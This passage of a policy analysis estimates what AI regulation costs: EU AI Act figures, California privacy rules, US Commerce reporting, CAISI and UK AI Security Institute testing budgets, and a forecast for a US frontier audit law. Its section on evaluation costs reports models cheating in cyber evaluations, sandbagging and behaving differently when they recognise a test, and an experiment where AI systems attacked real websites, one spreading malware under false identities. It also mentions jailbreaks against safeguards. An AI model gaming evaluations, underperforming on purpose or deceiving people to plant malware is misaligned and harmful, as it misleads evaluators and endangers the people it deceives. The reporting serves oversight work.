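The total consists of €10,977 for 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, €12,800 for a fifth of an extra employee, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data. It is 17.2% of the €170,000.

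The €32 wage is the EU average for the information and communication industry. Most of the experts at a workshop said it was too low for AI specialists, but the researchers kept it because those experts worked in richer economies. The researchers excluded the cost of outside legal advice. They also excluded the cost of entering the market late, which they acknowledged was major.

Renda and colleagues estimated the EU total from a forecast that Europeans would spend €66.3 billion on AI in 2025. If every system had to comply, the cost that year would be €11.4 billion. They subtracted 36% for business as usual and learning, leaving €7.3 billion, and then assumed that only 10% of AI would count as high-risk, leaving €726 million. A lower market forecast gave €347 million.

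Neither reduction came from data on what AI developers do. For the first, the researchers ranked industries by how intensively they use data. They assumed that the IT industry already did half the required work and that other industries would partly or fully catch up by 2025. For the second, they said the true share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition. The Commission expected a share of 5% to 15%.

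The researchers estimated that certification would cost an extra €16,800–23,000 if a notified body examined one unit. A company could instead have its *quality management system* certified, meaning the documented procedures it uses to control how it designs and tests products. Setting up a new system and getting one product through would cost €193,000–330,050, plus €71,400 a year afterwards. These figures came mainly from one expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching a single medical device. Six of 11 workshop participants thought these estimates were the most realistic.

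Adding examinations by notified bodies doubles the 2025 total to €1.45 billion. That is probably too high for the law that passed, which lets providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves. The researchers also assumed the rules would apply from 2022. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no actual costs yet to compare with these figures.

### From €726 million to €31 billion

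In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, published a much higher estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) says the analysis excluded unquantifiable costs, such as deterred investment and entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

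The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the Brussels think tank that led the 2021 study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The paper suggests that the Center for Data Innovation probably multiplied the 17% by the upper forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. That forecast totals €182 billion, and 17% of it is €31 billion, which matches the Center's estimate. The study's own reductions bring the cost over the same five years down to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

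CEPS was defending its own study, but its two objections to the larger total were right. Most AI would not be high-risk, so the five requirements would not apply to it. Even for high-risk systems, the full 17% would apply only to a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the high-risk share. The Center for Data Innovation counted whole sectors, including education and health, and concluded that about 35% of the economy by value was high-risk. The law lists only particular uses within those sectors, such as software that assesses students or decides who gets a place at a school.

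Mueller defended the €31 billion estimate in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), arguing that the debate depended on what fraction of AI would be high-risk. That is true, and in 2021 nobody knew the fraction. But even if 35% of all AI spending were high-risk and no company had already done any of the work, the five-year cost would be about €11 billion. Mueller also said the estimate included quality management systems, which the Commission had left out because its staff thought most AI companies already had them. Including these systems cannot explain the €31 billion, because 17% of all AI spending already reaches that total without them.

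The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still repeats the larger number. It also cites an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That figure equals the top of the 2021 study's range for high-risk compliance worldwide in 2025. If the figure came from that study, the EU's share would be €726 million.

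### What "17%" and "€400,000" apply to

A company with no compliance measures in place would spend an estimated 17% of a high-risk AI system's €170,000 development cost each year to meet five requirements. The estimate falls to 11% after subtracting what companies would do anyway and allowing for learning. It excludes the cost of certification.

People tend to drop these conditions when they repeat the figure. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes 17% as the most that compliance assessments add to the cost of an AI project, and gives €7,500 as the cost of assessing one system. In the 2021 study, €7,500 is the most a notified body would charge for a two-and-a-half-day review of one product's documents, and the company would spend another €10,000–30,000 writing them.

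The percentage also applies poorly to systems of other sizes, because much of the work, such as reading the rules, takes about as long for a small system as for a large one. If a €50,000 system needed the same €29,277 of work, that work would equal 59% of the system's cost. The study assumes that costs rise in proportion to spending. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) models a company with 150 employees that spends about €3.4 million a year on AI research and development. The 2021 method would treat that spending as 20 units and put the company's costs at €586,000 a year, as if its staff had to learn the rules 20 times.

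The Center for Data Innovation estimated that a small business could pay €400,000 for one high-risk product. Tech Monitor reported that an EU official called this false, and CEPS guessed that the center had added the study's figures of €330,000 and €71,400. But the upper end of the study's own range is also close to €400,000. It gives a first-year cost of €264,400–401,450 for a company with 100 employees, one product and no quality management system.

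The €400,000 figure was therefore genuine, but the Center for Data Innovation applied it to a company of the wrong size, a small business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a company with 50 employees, the study's estimate is €216,000–319,000, or €159,000–202,000 if the company only needs to upgrade an existing system. Mueller added that €400,000 would equal about 40% of such a business's profits. But most of that cost would come in the first year, and the €71,400 for each later year would equal about 7%.

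### An estimate for general-purpose models

The estimates above were not meant for models on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That December, as EU negotiators argued over whether to regulate such models, the nonprofit The Future Society published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It estimates the cost per model of complying with the European Parliament's draft, which was the strictest version then under negotiation and differs from the final law.

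| Training computation | Investment per model | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality system | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | 1.34% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | €0.51 million | €0.16 million | €0.36 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | 0.07% |

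The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation of the smallest model would require five extra employees for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in computation. External evaluation had no real market price because academics and nonprofits did most of it, so the figures are based on interviews and on costs in other regulated industries. They allow for a second external evaluation if a model fails the first. The €360,000 estimate for documents and quality systems includes €330,000 taken from the 2021 study, so the two estimates are not independent.

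The compliance cost is a smaller share of the investment for larger models mainly because the investment rises 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold. The investment also includes the full price of the chips and other hardware, which accounts for €413 million of the €457 million for GPT-4. If the developer used the hardware for five models and split its price evenly among them, the share for GPT-4 would rise from 0.22% to about 0.8%.

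Applying the 17% figure to GPT-4 would give €79 million, about 76 times The Future Society's estimate of roughly €1 million. The lower figure is more believable for fees and labour because it is based on the staff a developer might hire. But it leaves out the cost of fixing any problems the evaluators find and the cost of delay, even though the internal evaluations would last three to five months. The Future Society also used its result to argue for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure.

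### California's estimate and its revision

The most detailed official estimate in the United States is California's, for privacy rules on risk assessments, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits. The automated-decision rules covered software that helps decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Behnke, Chang and colleagues prepared the figures for the state's privacy agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024). *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains how they reached them.

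After talking to people in the industry, Behnke and colleagues estimated that a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours. They averaged the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers to get $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per company. State privacy law covered 52,326 companies, but nobody knew how many would need an assessment, so the economists calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and averaged the results to get $207 million. This is equivalent to assuming that 58% of the companies would need one.

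They estimated that the changes for automated decisions would take programmers 240–360 hours per company, for a first-year total of $835 million. For both rules, they assumed that each later year would cost 15–30% as much as the first. The California Department of Finance (2024) put the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits, at $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years. After a small initial cost, the state would spend only $66,035 a year, or less than $2 for each covered company, which is probably too little for officials to read many risk assessments.

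The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, hired consultants to check the figures. CMC (2024) argued that the wage figures left out costs such as overtime, and that raising them by 30% would add more than $1 billion. The objection is reasonable, and GAO found the same kind of omission in federal paperwork estimates. According to CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), the consultants also assumed that AI could add $400 billion a year to the state's economy by 2036, so rules that discouraged even a small fraction of its use would cost tens of billions. This larger estimate is much more speculative, because it depends on a forecast of AI's economic effects and on a guess about how many companies would give up on AI.

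The agency formally proposed the rules on 22 November 2024, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), and narrowed them considerably the following May. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the agency expected this to cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, and the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%. The estimated ten-year cost of the package fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

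The estimate therefore halved before any company had complied, so any later comparison with actual spending should use the revised figure.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

Under an executive order by President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced AI models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected between zero and 15 companies to report, and estimated that this would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours a year per company if 15 report, or about 83 hours per report, and 1,000 hours a year per company if five do. The department did not convert the hours into money.

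Rinehart reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. The head of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, predicted costs of $570,000–815,500 a year per company. Even the lower amount works out to about $1,700 an hour for 333 hours of work, so the prediction must include far more hours or other large costs. It is also weak evidence because Pundi X does not build frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final, so there are no company records to check these estimates against.

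### Asking language models

Rinehart tried another way of checking the official hours in an exercise published with the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a regulated company's compliance officer and estimate how long the work would take.

| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
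| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that the models consistently gave much higher figures than the official ones, which suggested that agencies were underestimating the burden. Claude's first-year estimates fit this conclusion, but those from Grok and ChatGPT fit it less well. For the Commerce Department's reports, Grok's estimate was only 14% above the official figure, and ChatGPT's was below it. The models' results were more alike for later years, when all three gave higher estimates than the state did for the time California's rules would take.

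Agreement of this kind is weak evidence because the models could share the same error. Each estimate can be split into three parts:

model's estimate = true hours + error shared by the models + model's own error

Averaging estimates from many models removes most of their individual errors but leaves any error they share. Their developers trained them on much of the same public text, including advice from consultants who sell compliance services and complaints from businesses that oppose regulation. Rinehart also gave each model the same role. If the shared text and role led every model to overestimate by 200 hours, the average of a hundred models would be very stable but still 200 hours too high.

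Language models can share a bias towards leniency when judging compliance with AI rules. Marino and colleagues asked ten models to judge from descriptions whether AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act, and compared their scores with legal experts' scores. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the median expert in 54% of cases and stricter in only 2%. GPT-4o also tended to be lenient. Telling it to be harsh reduced the bias but made its scores less accurate in other ways. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts on a five-point scale in all but seven of 120 cases.

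The researchers could detect these biases because they had the experts' scores to compare against. Rinehart had no measured hours for comparison, and a more capable model would not have supplied them. A forecaster could test the method by asking models about forms whose completion times are known from surveys, such as some US tax returns. If the models' estimates were consistently 50% too high, the forecaster could correct for that.

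Separately, the exercise appears to overstate the cost of California's risk assessments about ninefold. Rinehart valued them at $4–7 billion over ten years using the state's own inputs, but the first year would cost $207 million and each of the next nine $31–62 million, which adds up to $0.5–0.8 billion. The published totals match what one gets by counting the full ten-year cost in every year. The totals for the automated-decision rules have the same problem, but the hours per company do not.

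### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Method | Unit and result | Main costs left out | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | Standard cost model | €29,277 a year per €170,000 of high-risk AI | Legal advice, delay | Worked for the Commission, which proposed the law |
| Mueller | About 17% of all forecast AI spending | €31 billion for the EU over five years | Deterred investment | Think tank opposed to the law |
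| The Future Society | Staff time and fees | 0.07–1.34% of investment per model | Delay, fixing problems | Nonprofit that wanted stricter rules |
| Behnke and colleagues | Standard cost model | 120 hours per company for a first risk assessment | Overtime, lost use of automation | Worked for the agency writing the rules |
| CMC | California's model with higher pay | Over $1 billion more than the state's estimate | Counts lost automation separately | Worked for a business lobby |
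| Commerce Department | Hours for all respondents | 5,000 hours a year | Any conversion to money | Wrote the rule |
| Rinehart | Three language models | 280–1,140 hours per company for the Commerce rule | Delay | Critic of broad AI regulation |

The estimates generally lean in the direction that suits the groups that published them. They could still be correct, but averaging them would not give a neutral forecast, because the average would depend on how many groups on each side had published one.

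Changing one assumption at a time in the 2021 study shows which of them matters most. The starting point is its estimate of €726 million for high-risk compliance in 2025, without certification:

| Assumption | Study's value | Alternative | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending in the EU | €66.3 billion | €31.7 billion | €347 million |
| Reduction for business as usual and learning | 36% | None | €1,141 million |
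| Pay for all staff | €32 an hour | Double | €1,316 million |
| Share of AI that is high-risk | 10% | 5% | €363 million |
| | | 15% | €1,089 million |
| | | 100% | €7,261 million |

The share of AI systems classified as high-risk has the largest effect on the cost estimate. The Commission's range of 5–15% changes the cost by a factor of three, compared with about two for the market forecast and 1.8 for doubling pay. Legislators set that share when they define what is high-risk, so an estimate with accurate hours and wages can still be far off if the definition changes. California's revision had a similar effect.

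A frontier law differs because its thresholds limit it to a few developers, so the total cost depends more on the hours each developer spends. That total would probably stay small even if the official estimate of hours were badly wrong. At $150 an hour, the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours comes to $750,000 a year for the whole industry. Ten times as many hours would cost $7.5 million, which is less than the cost of delaying a single model by one week at the hypothetical $40 million a month used earlier.

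## What AI evaluations have cost and how long they have taken

The published estimates for AI rules are predictions, and there are few actual costs to compare them with. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, which have tested frontier models for about two years or more. Developers took part voluntarily and neither body could block a release, so the two bodies' records show what testing costs when a launch does not depend on the result. Mandatory tests would probably cost more, because developers would have more reason to dispute the findings.

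### CAISI's record and budget

CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total seems to include tests done after release as well as pre-release reviews. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

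Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so reports put its annual budget at either $10 million or $15 million. The choice of figure explains most of the disagreement over how its funding compares with that of its British counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and finds that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

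CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director has filled in since. By October, the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give CAISI's work to a new office in the same department, and a forecast that assumes steady leadership in that office's first year would be optimistic.

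Researchers also have less published information to use than they did. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a June instruction for CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out the president's executive order on AI. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

### Britain's larger institute

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

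A forecaster has to estimate the price of a test from staff time, because these budgets can't simply be divided by the number of tests. Two years at current funding would be £132 million for the British institute, or £4.4 million per model, and $30 million for CAISI, or $750,000 per evaluation. But the British budget also pays for research, software tools and advice to the rest of government, and CAISI may have counted several evaluations of one model separately.

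The British institute's extra money seems to have bought more thorough testing. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, since its agreements allow for classified work.

### What an adequate testing body would cost

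Several groups have estimated what CAISI needs. The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money. It interviewed members of evaluation organisations and estimated the cost of each task the White House had assigned to CAISI. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a larger body with its own high-security computing facilities. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of models before release.

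| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026, including the loan | $15 million |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million |
| Sexton | At least $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

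The House figure reflects a procedural limit more than an estimate of need. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted to authorise more, but House rules capped the bill at $20 million. The other proposals differ mostly in what the body would do. The limited version would run basic tests for the most serious risks, while the full version would test more often, follow foreign AI projects and help write international standards. A forecaster estimating the cost of a new law should therefore list the tasks it assigns before using any of these totals.

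Staff make up most of the expense. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration, which comes to about $350,000 per person. At that rate, all of CAISI's $15 million would pay for 43 people. The computing budget is equal to 8% of the budget for staff and overheads, and the budget for outside contracts is equal to 10%, so computing is about 7% of the full $84 million.

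In the same estimate, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million a year, while running the tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. The think tank expects development costs to fall over time because evaluators can use a finished test for years without a major update. That seems too hopeful, because evaluators have to keep writing harder tests to find the limits of new models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and, in 2025, some tasks that usually require ten years of experience.

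### How long testers have a model

Testing does not delay a model's release if the testers' access period fits within the developer's launch preparations. Under a voluntary system, the developer can also release the model before the testers finish.

The US government has said little about how long its reviews should take. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

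Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the goodwill of developers. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Its stated reason was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House later dropped the request, a change that *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes as a softer stance on international safety work. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

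If the request had stood, the two governments would have tested models one after the other rather than in parallel. If each test takes 20 days and the developer waits for both, testing in sequence takes 40 days instead of 20. At the hypothetical $40 million a month used earlier, the extra 20 days would cost about $27 million. The NRC saved months on its Kemmerer review by running its stages in parallel, and AI testers could lose as much time by testing in sequence.

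Voluntary access also makes the record unrepresentative, because it leaves out models that developers choose not to submit. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model to the British institute. If developers hold back models when they are short of time, the completed tests will make testing look easier to fit into a launch than it is.

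### Two models held up in 2026

The US government restricted one model and reportedly delayed another in the summer of 2026, without a licensing law.

On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Anthropic said it could not enforce this in practice and had to shut the models down for everyone. It also said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*).

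The government was concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which another company had found and reported to officials. According to Sexton, those officials had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Londoño describes the evidence as verbal, with no expert report to support it. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision.

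By 17 July, Fable was back with new guardrails, which switch users to weaker models more often. Londoño describes the shutdown as lasting weeks, so it lasted between two and five weeks. At $40 million a month, that would cost between $19 million and $47 million, and the upper figure is about three times CAISI's annual budget. The actual loss could be smaller if customers moved to Anthropic's other models, or larger if they moved to a competitor and stayed there.

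In the second case, OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 to satisfy a reported request from the White House, and Transformer says the administration later approved it. The case shows that an informal request can delay a release, but neither Londoño nor Transformer says how long the delay lasted.

Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, and Sexton, of Third Way, agree that the process was arbitrary, although Cato opposes pre-approval of AI models and Third Way supports it. Londoño also concludes that companies that refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case supports a different worry, because Anthropic says it cooperated with the tests and lost access anyway.

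These cases are evidence of how often officials would use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Two interventions by mid-July make the earlier illustration of one order per hundred releases look low. But both came from the same administration, within weeks of its executive order, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War. The Act's conditions and time limits might also lead officials to use its power less freely than they used export controls.

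### The cost of running tests

The computing for an AI evaluation can be cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. They ran agents built on nine models through nine sets of tasks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Longer tasks, more expensive models, and repeating each task many times to measure rare behaviour would all raise the total cost.

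People cost far more. To say whether a model matches a skilled person, evaluators usually pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks, which they call a *human baseline*. The cost is:

baseline cost = tasks × people per task × hours per attempt × hourly pay

A human baseline in which three people attempt each of 100 tasks at $150 an hour would cost $45,000 if each attempt took an hour, close to the total computing cost of the agent tests. At 27 hours per attempt, it would cost about $1.2 million.

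METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled human up to about 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If evaluators kept up by writing longer tasks, the cost of a baseline would rise tenfold in a year.

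In late 2025, Computer Weekly reported that the British institute had found a slower trend for cybersecurity tasks, with a doubling every eight months. At that rate, the cost would nearly triple in a year. A forecast of next year's testing costs therefore depends heavily on a trend that has recently sped up.

Evaluators can compare several models with the same baseline, so the $1.2 million baseline would cost about $120,000 per model if they used it for ten. They can also save money by using one person per task instead of three, or by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take, but either would make the comparison less reliable.

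*Red-teaming*, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, gets more expensive as safeguards improve. The British institute's red-teamers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request. Over several generations of models, the time they needed rose to several hours. At $150 an hour, six hours of work costs only $900. A search that finds nothing costs more, because the red-teamers have to decide how long to keep looking before they call the safeguards adequate. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to make that judgement, so it would probably need more time than a tester who only had to report weaknesses.

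Some risks can be tested only on large numbers of people. The British institute's study of whether AI can change people's opinions had more than 76,000 participants. Paying each of them $5 would cost over $380,000, not including the cost of researchers' work.

### Models that cheat, and tests that escape

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that cheats can score well without having the ability the task was meant to measure. The institute has also experimented with ways to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability during a test. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators have to make tests more realistic and compare results across several versions.

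Both problems add labour. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see how it reached its answers. At two minutes a page, reading 300 pages would take ten hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $1,500, about 800 times the average computing cost of a run in the agent tests. Using another model to read the pages would be much cheaper, but evaluators would then need to check how much that model missed.

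A test that goes wrong can also delay later ones. Eastern Eye reported that in one British experiment in July, 10 of 122 AI systems attacked real websites instead of the simulated ones they were meant to target. One wrote malicious software, contacted software owners under false identities and tried to persuade them to install it. The institute said the attempts did no real-world harm, but it halted some testing programmes while it reviewed its procedures. It acknowledged that it should not have given the systems unrestricted internet access.

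The effect of such a halt depends on the law. Under a 45-day access rule like the one in the failed Senate bill, a two-week halt would leave the tester about a month, after which the developer could release the model with less testing. Under licensing, the developer would have to wait two weeks longer.

Shared tools push costs down. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect it to lower the cost of entering the market if the government keeps supporting it. Governments can also divide the work, as the British institute and CAISI did when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But software mostly saves on building and running tests. The few specialists in the field still have to design realistic tasks and interpret strange results.

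### What private evaluators might charge

An audit law would send much of this work to private firms, whose prices are mostly unpublished but can be estimated from staff costs. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person per year, a team of five working for four weeks would cost about $135,000, plus computing, human baselines and profit. A private firm might have to pay its staff more, because frontier developers compete for the same people and the $350,000 is based on a government salary.

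Figures for the wider AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers, would understate the cost of evaluating frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the industry has created 12,500 jobs in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, or about £80,000 per job. Most of this work probably has little to do with frontier models, and the £1 billion is value added, which excludes what the firms buy from others.

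The same article cites forecasts of up to $276 billion a year for the global assurance market by 2030. Using this as the cost of a frontier AI law would repeat the mistake behind the €31 billion estimate for the EU, which applied the cost of rules that cover only some AI to all AI.

The price could also depend on who pays. Sexton warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the developers they assess would be paying them. If developers could choose the cheapest assessor, assessors might keep prices down by spending less time on each assessment. Low prices in the first years would then be poor evidence of what a proper assessment costs.

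### Compliance with laws already in force

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models should eventually provide better evidence. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act. But neither SB 53 nor the code requires developers to publish their compliance costs, so the figures would have to come from the companies or from a survey.

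In *Trust but Verify*, published about a year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. These decisions will change how many hours developers spend on compliance. A ten-page framework that a company updates once a year takes much less work than one that officials expect it to justify line by line. Spending in the first year may therefore overstate later spending, because developers have to set up new procedures at the start, or understate it, because regulators may ask for more once they have read the first round of documents.

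Even complete accounts of a developer's spending would not show how much of it the law caused. The largest developers were testing their models and publishing system cards before SB 53 existed. Suppose a developer has 20 people on this work at $350,000 each and hires two more because of the law. Its accounts would show $7.7 million of spending on evaluation and safety documents, but the law would have caused only $700,000 of it. Renda and colleagues had to guess what share of spending would have happened anyway when they cut their EU estimate by 36%. California could measure that share by asking developers how many people did the work before the law took effect, though the answers will get less reliable the longer it waits.

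## A worked forecast for a US frontier AI audit law

Comparing two versions of a US law shows how much a forecast depends on whether developers must wait to release a model. In the audit design, which follows the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs assess each very large developer at least every six months, and the developer can release models in the meantime. In the approval design, the same developer may not release a new model until the Under Secretary approves it based on an IVO's report. The Under Secretary has 45 days to decide, but the developer must keep waiting if the decision is late.

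The forecast is an illustration. Its base rates come from past regimes, but the adjustments are judgements, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic. Each interval should have an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Four assumptions apply throughout:

- A developer releases four new or substantially modified models a year.
- Each release adds $40 million a month to the developer's profit, compared with the model it replaces.
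- Launch preparations take 30 days and can run alongside a review.
- A technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads.

### Time to the first licensed assessor

The office must write the regulations before it can license anybody under them. If the delays match the averages for past US rules, the regulations will appear 19 to 23 months after enactment, so the forecast uses a median of 21 months. It includes a one-in-ten chance that they take more than 48 months, roughly the time agencies needed to finish half of the Dodd-Frank rules. An office with three sets of regulations to write should rarely take that long, although CISA has already spent longer on one.

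The best comparison for the licence is BSI, which took about 20 months to become the first assessor to qualify under the EU's medical-device law. A single US office would not have to coordinate with national authorities, and applicants could prepare while it wrote the regulations. The median forecast is therefore 10 months, half of BSI's time, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 20. A much faster licence is unlikely because, under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate and may have to consult expert panels on particular risks.

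The two medians add up to 31 months, but the median of the total is slightly higher because both stages are right-skewed. If the stages are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for skewed durations, the first licence arrives after a median of 33 months, with an interval of 18 to 60 months. The duty to hire an IVO starts a year later, so a typical developer would face it almost four years after enactment.

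The approval design also needs regulations on when to refuse a model and how a developer can appeal. Allowing four more months for them, with the same relative spread, gives a median of 37 months and an interval of 20 to 70.

### Time for each model

Under the audit design, the assessment runs while the model is on sale. Proposed access periods roughly indicate how long testers expect to need. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before release, and the June executive order allows up to 30, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The forecast assumes a total of 60 days: 30 for testing and the 30 that the FRONTIER Act gives a developer to send its response to the Under Secretary.

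The low end is 42 days: 21 for testing, 14 for the developer's reply to the IVO and seven for the IVO's opinion on that reply. The high end is 180 days, because the IVO must report at least every six months. Most EU device assessors needed more than a year to issue a new certificate, so some IVOs would probably reach the 180-day limit before finishing and have to report the gaps in their work.

For the approval design, past reviews suggest how long a 45-day review might take in practice. The estimate multiplies 45 days by the ratio of the time past cases took to their deadline or schedule. The ratio for environmental review compares times from 2010 to 2018 with the two-year limit that Congress set later. The ratio for drugs uses the FDA's standard 10-month goal, which makes it slightly too low because some of the drugs had a six-month goal.

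| Reference class | Typical review | Slow review | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statements, to decision | 79 days | 158 days | 101 days |
| Drug applications, to approval | 45 days | 88 days | 75 days |
| Six recent reactor reviews | 36 days | 43 days | 36 days |

A slow review is one that about a fifth of cases exceeded, except for reactors, where it is the slowest of the six.

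A new office would probably be slower than the FDA, which has decades of practice, but its task would be narrower than reviewing a highway. The median forecast is therefore 60 days. The low end is the reactor figure of 36 days. The high end is 160 days, and a tenth of the drug approvals and about a fifth of the environmental reviews would exceed it. Adding 30 days to prepare the application gives a total of 90 days, with an interval of 66 to 190.

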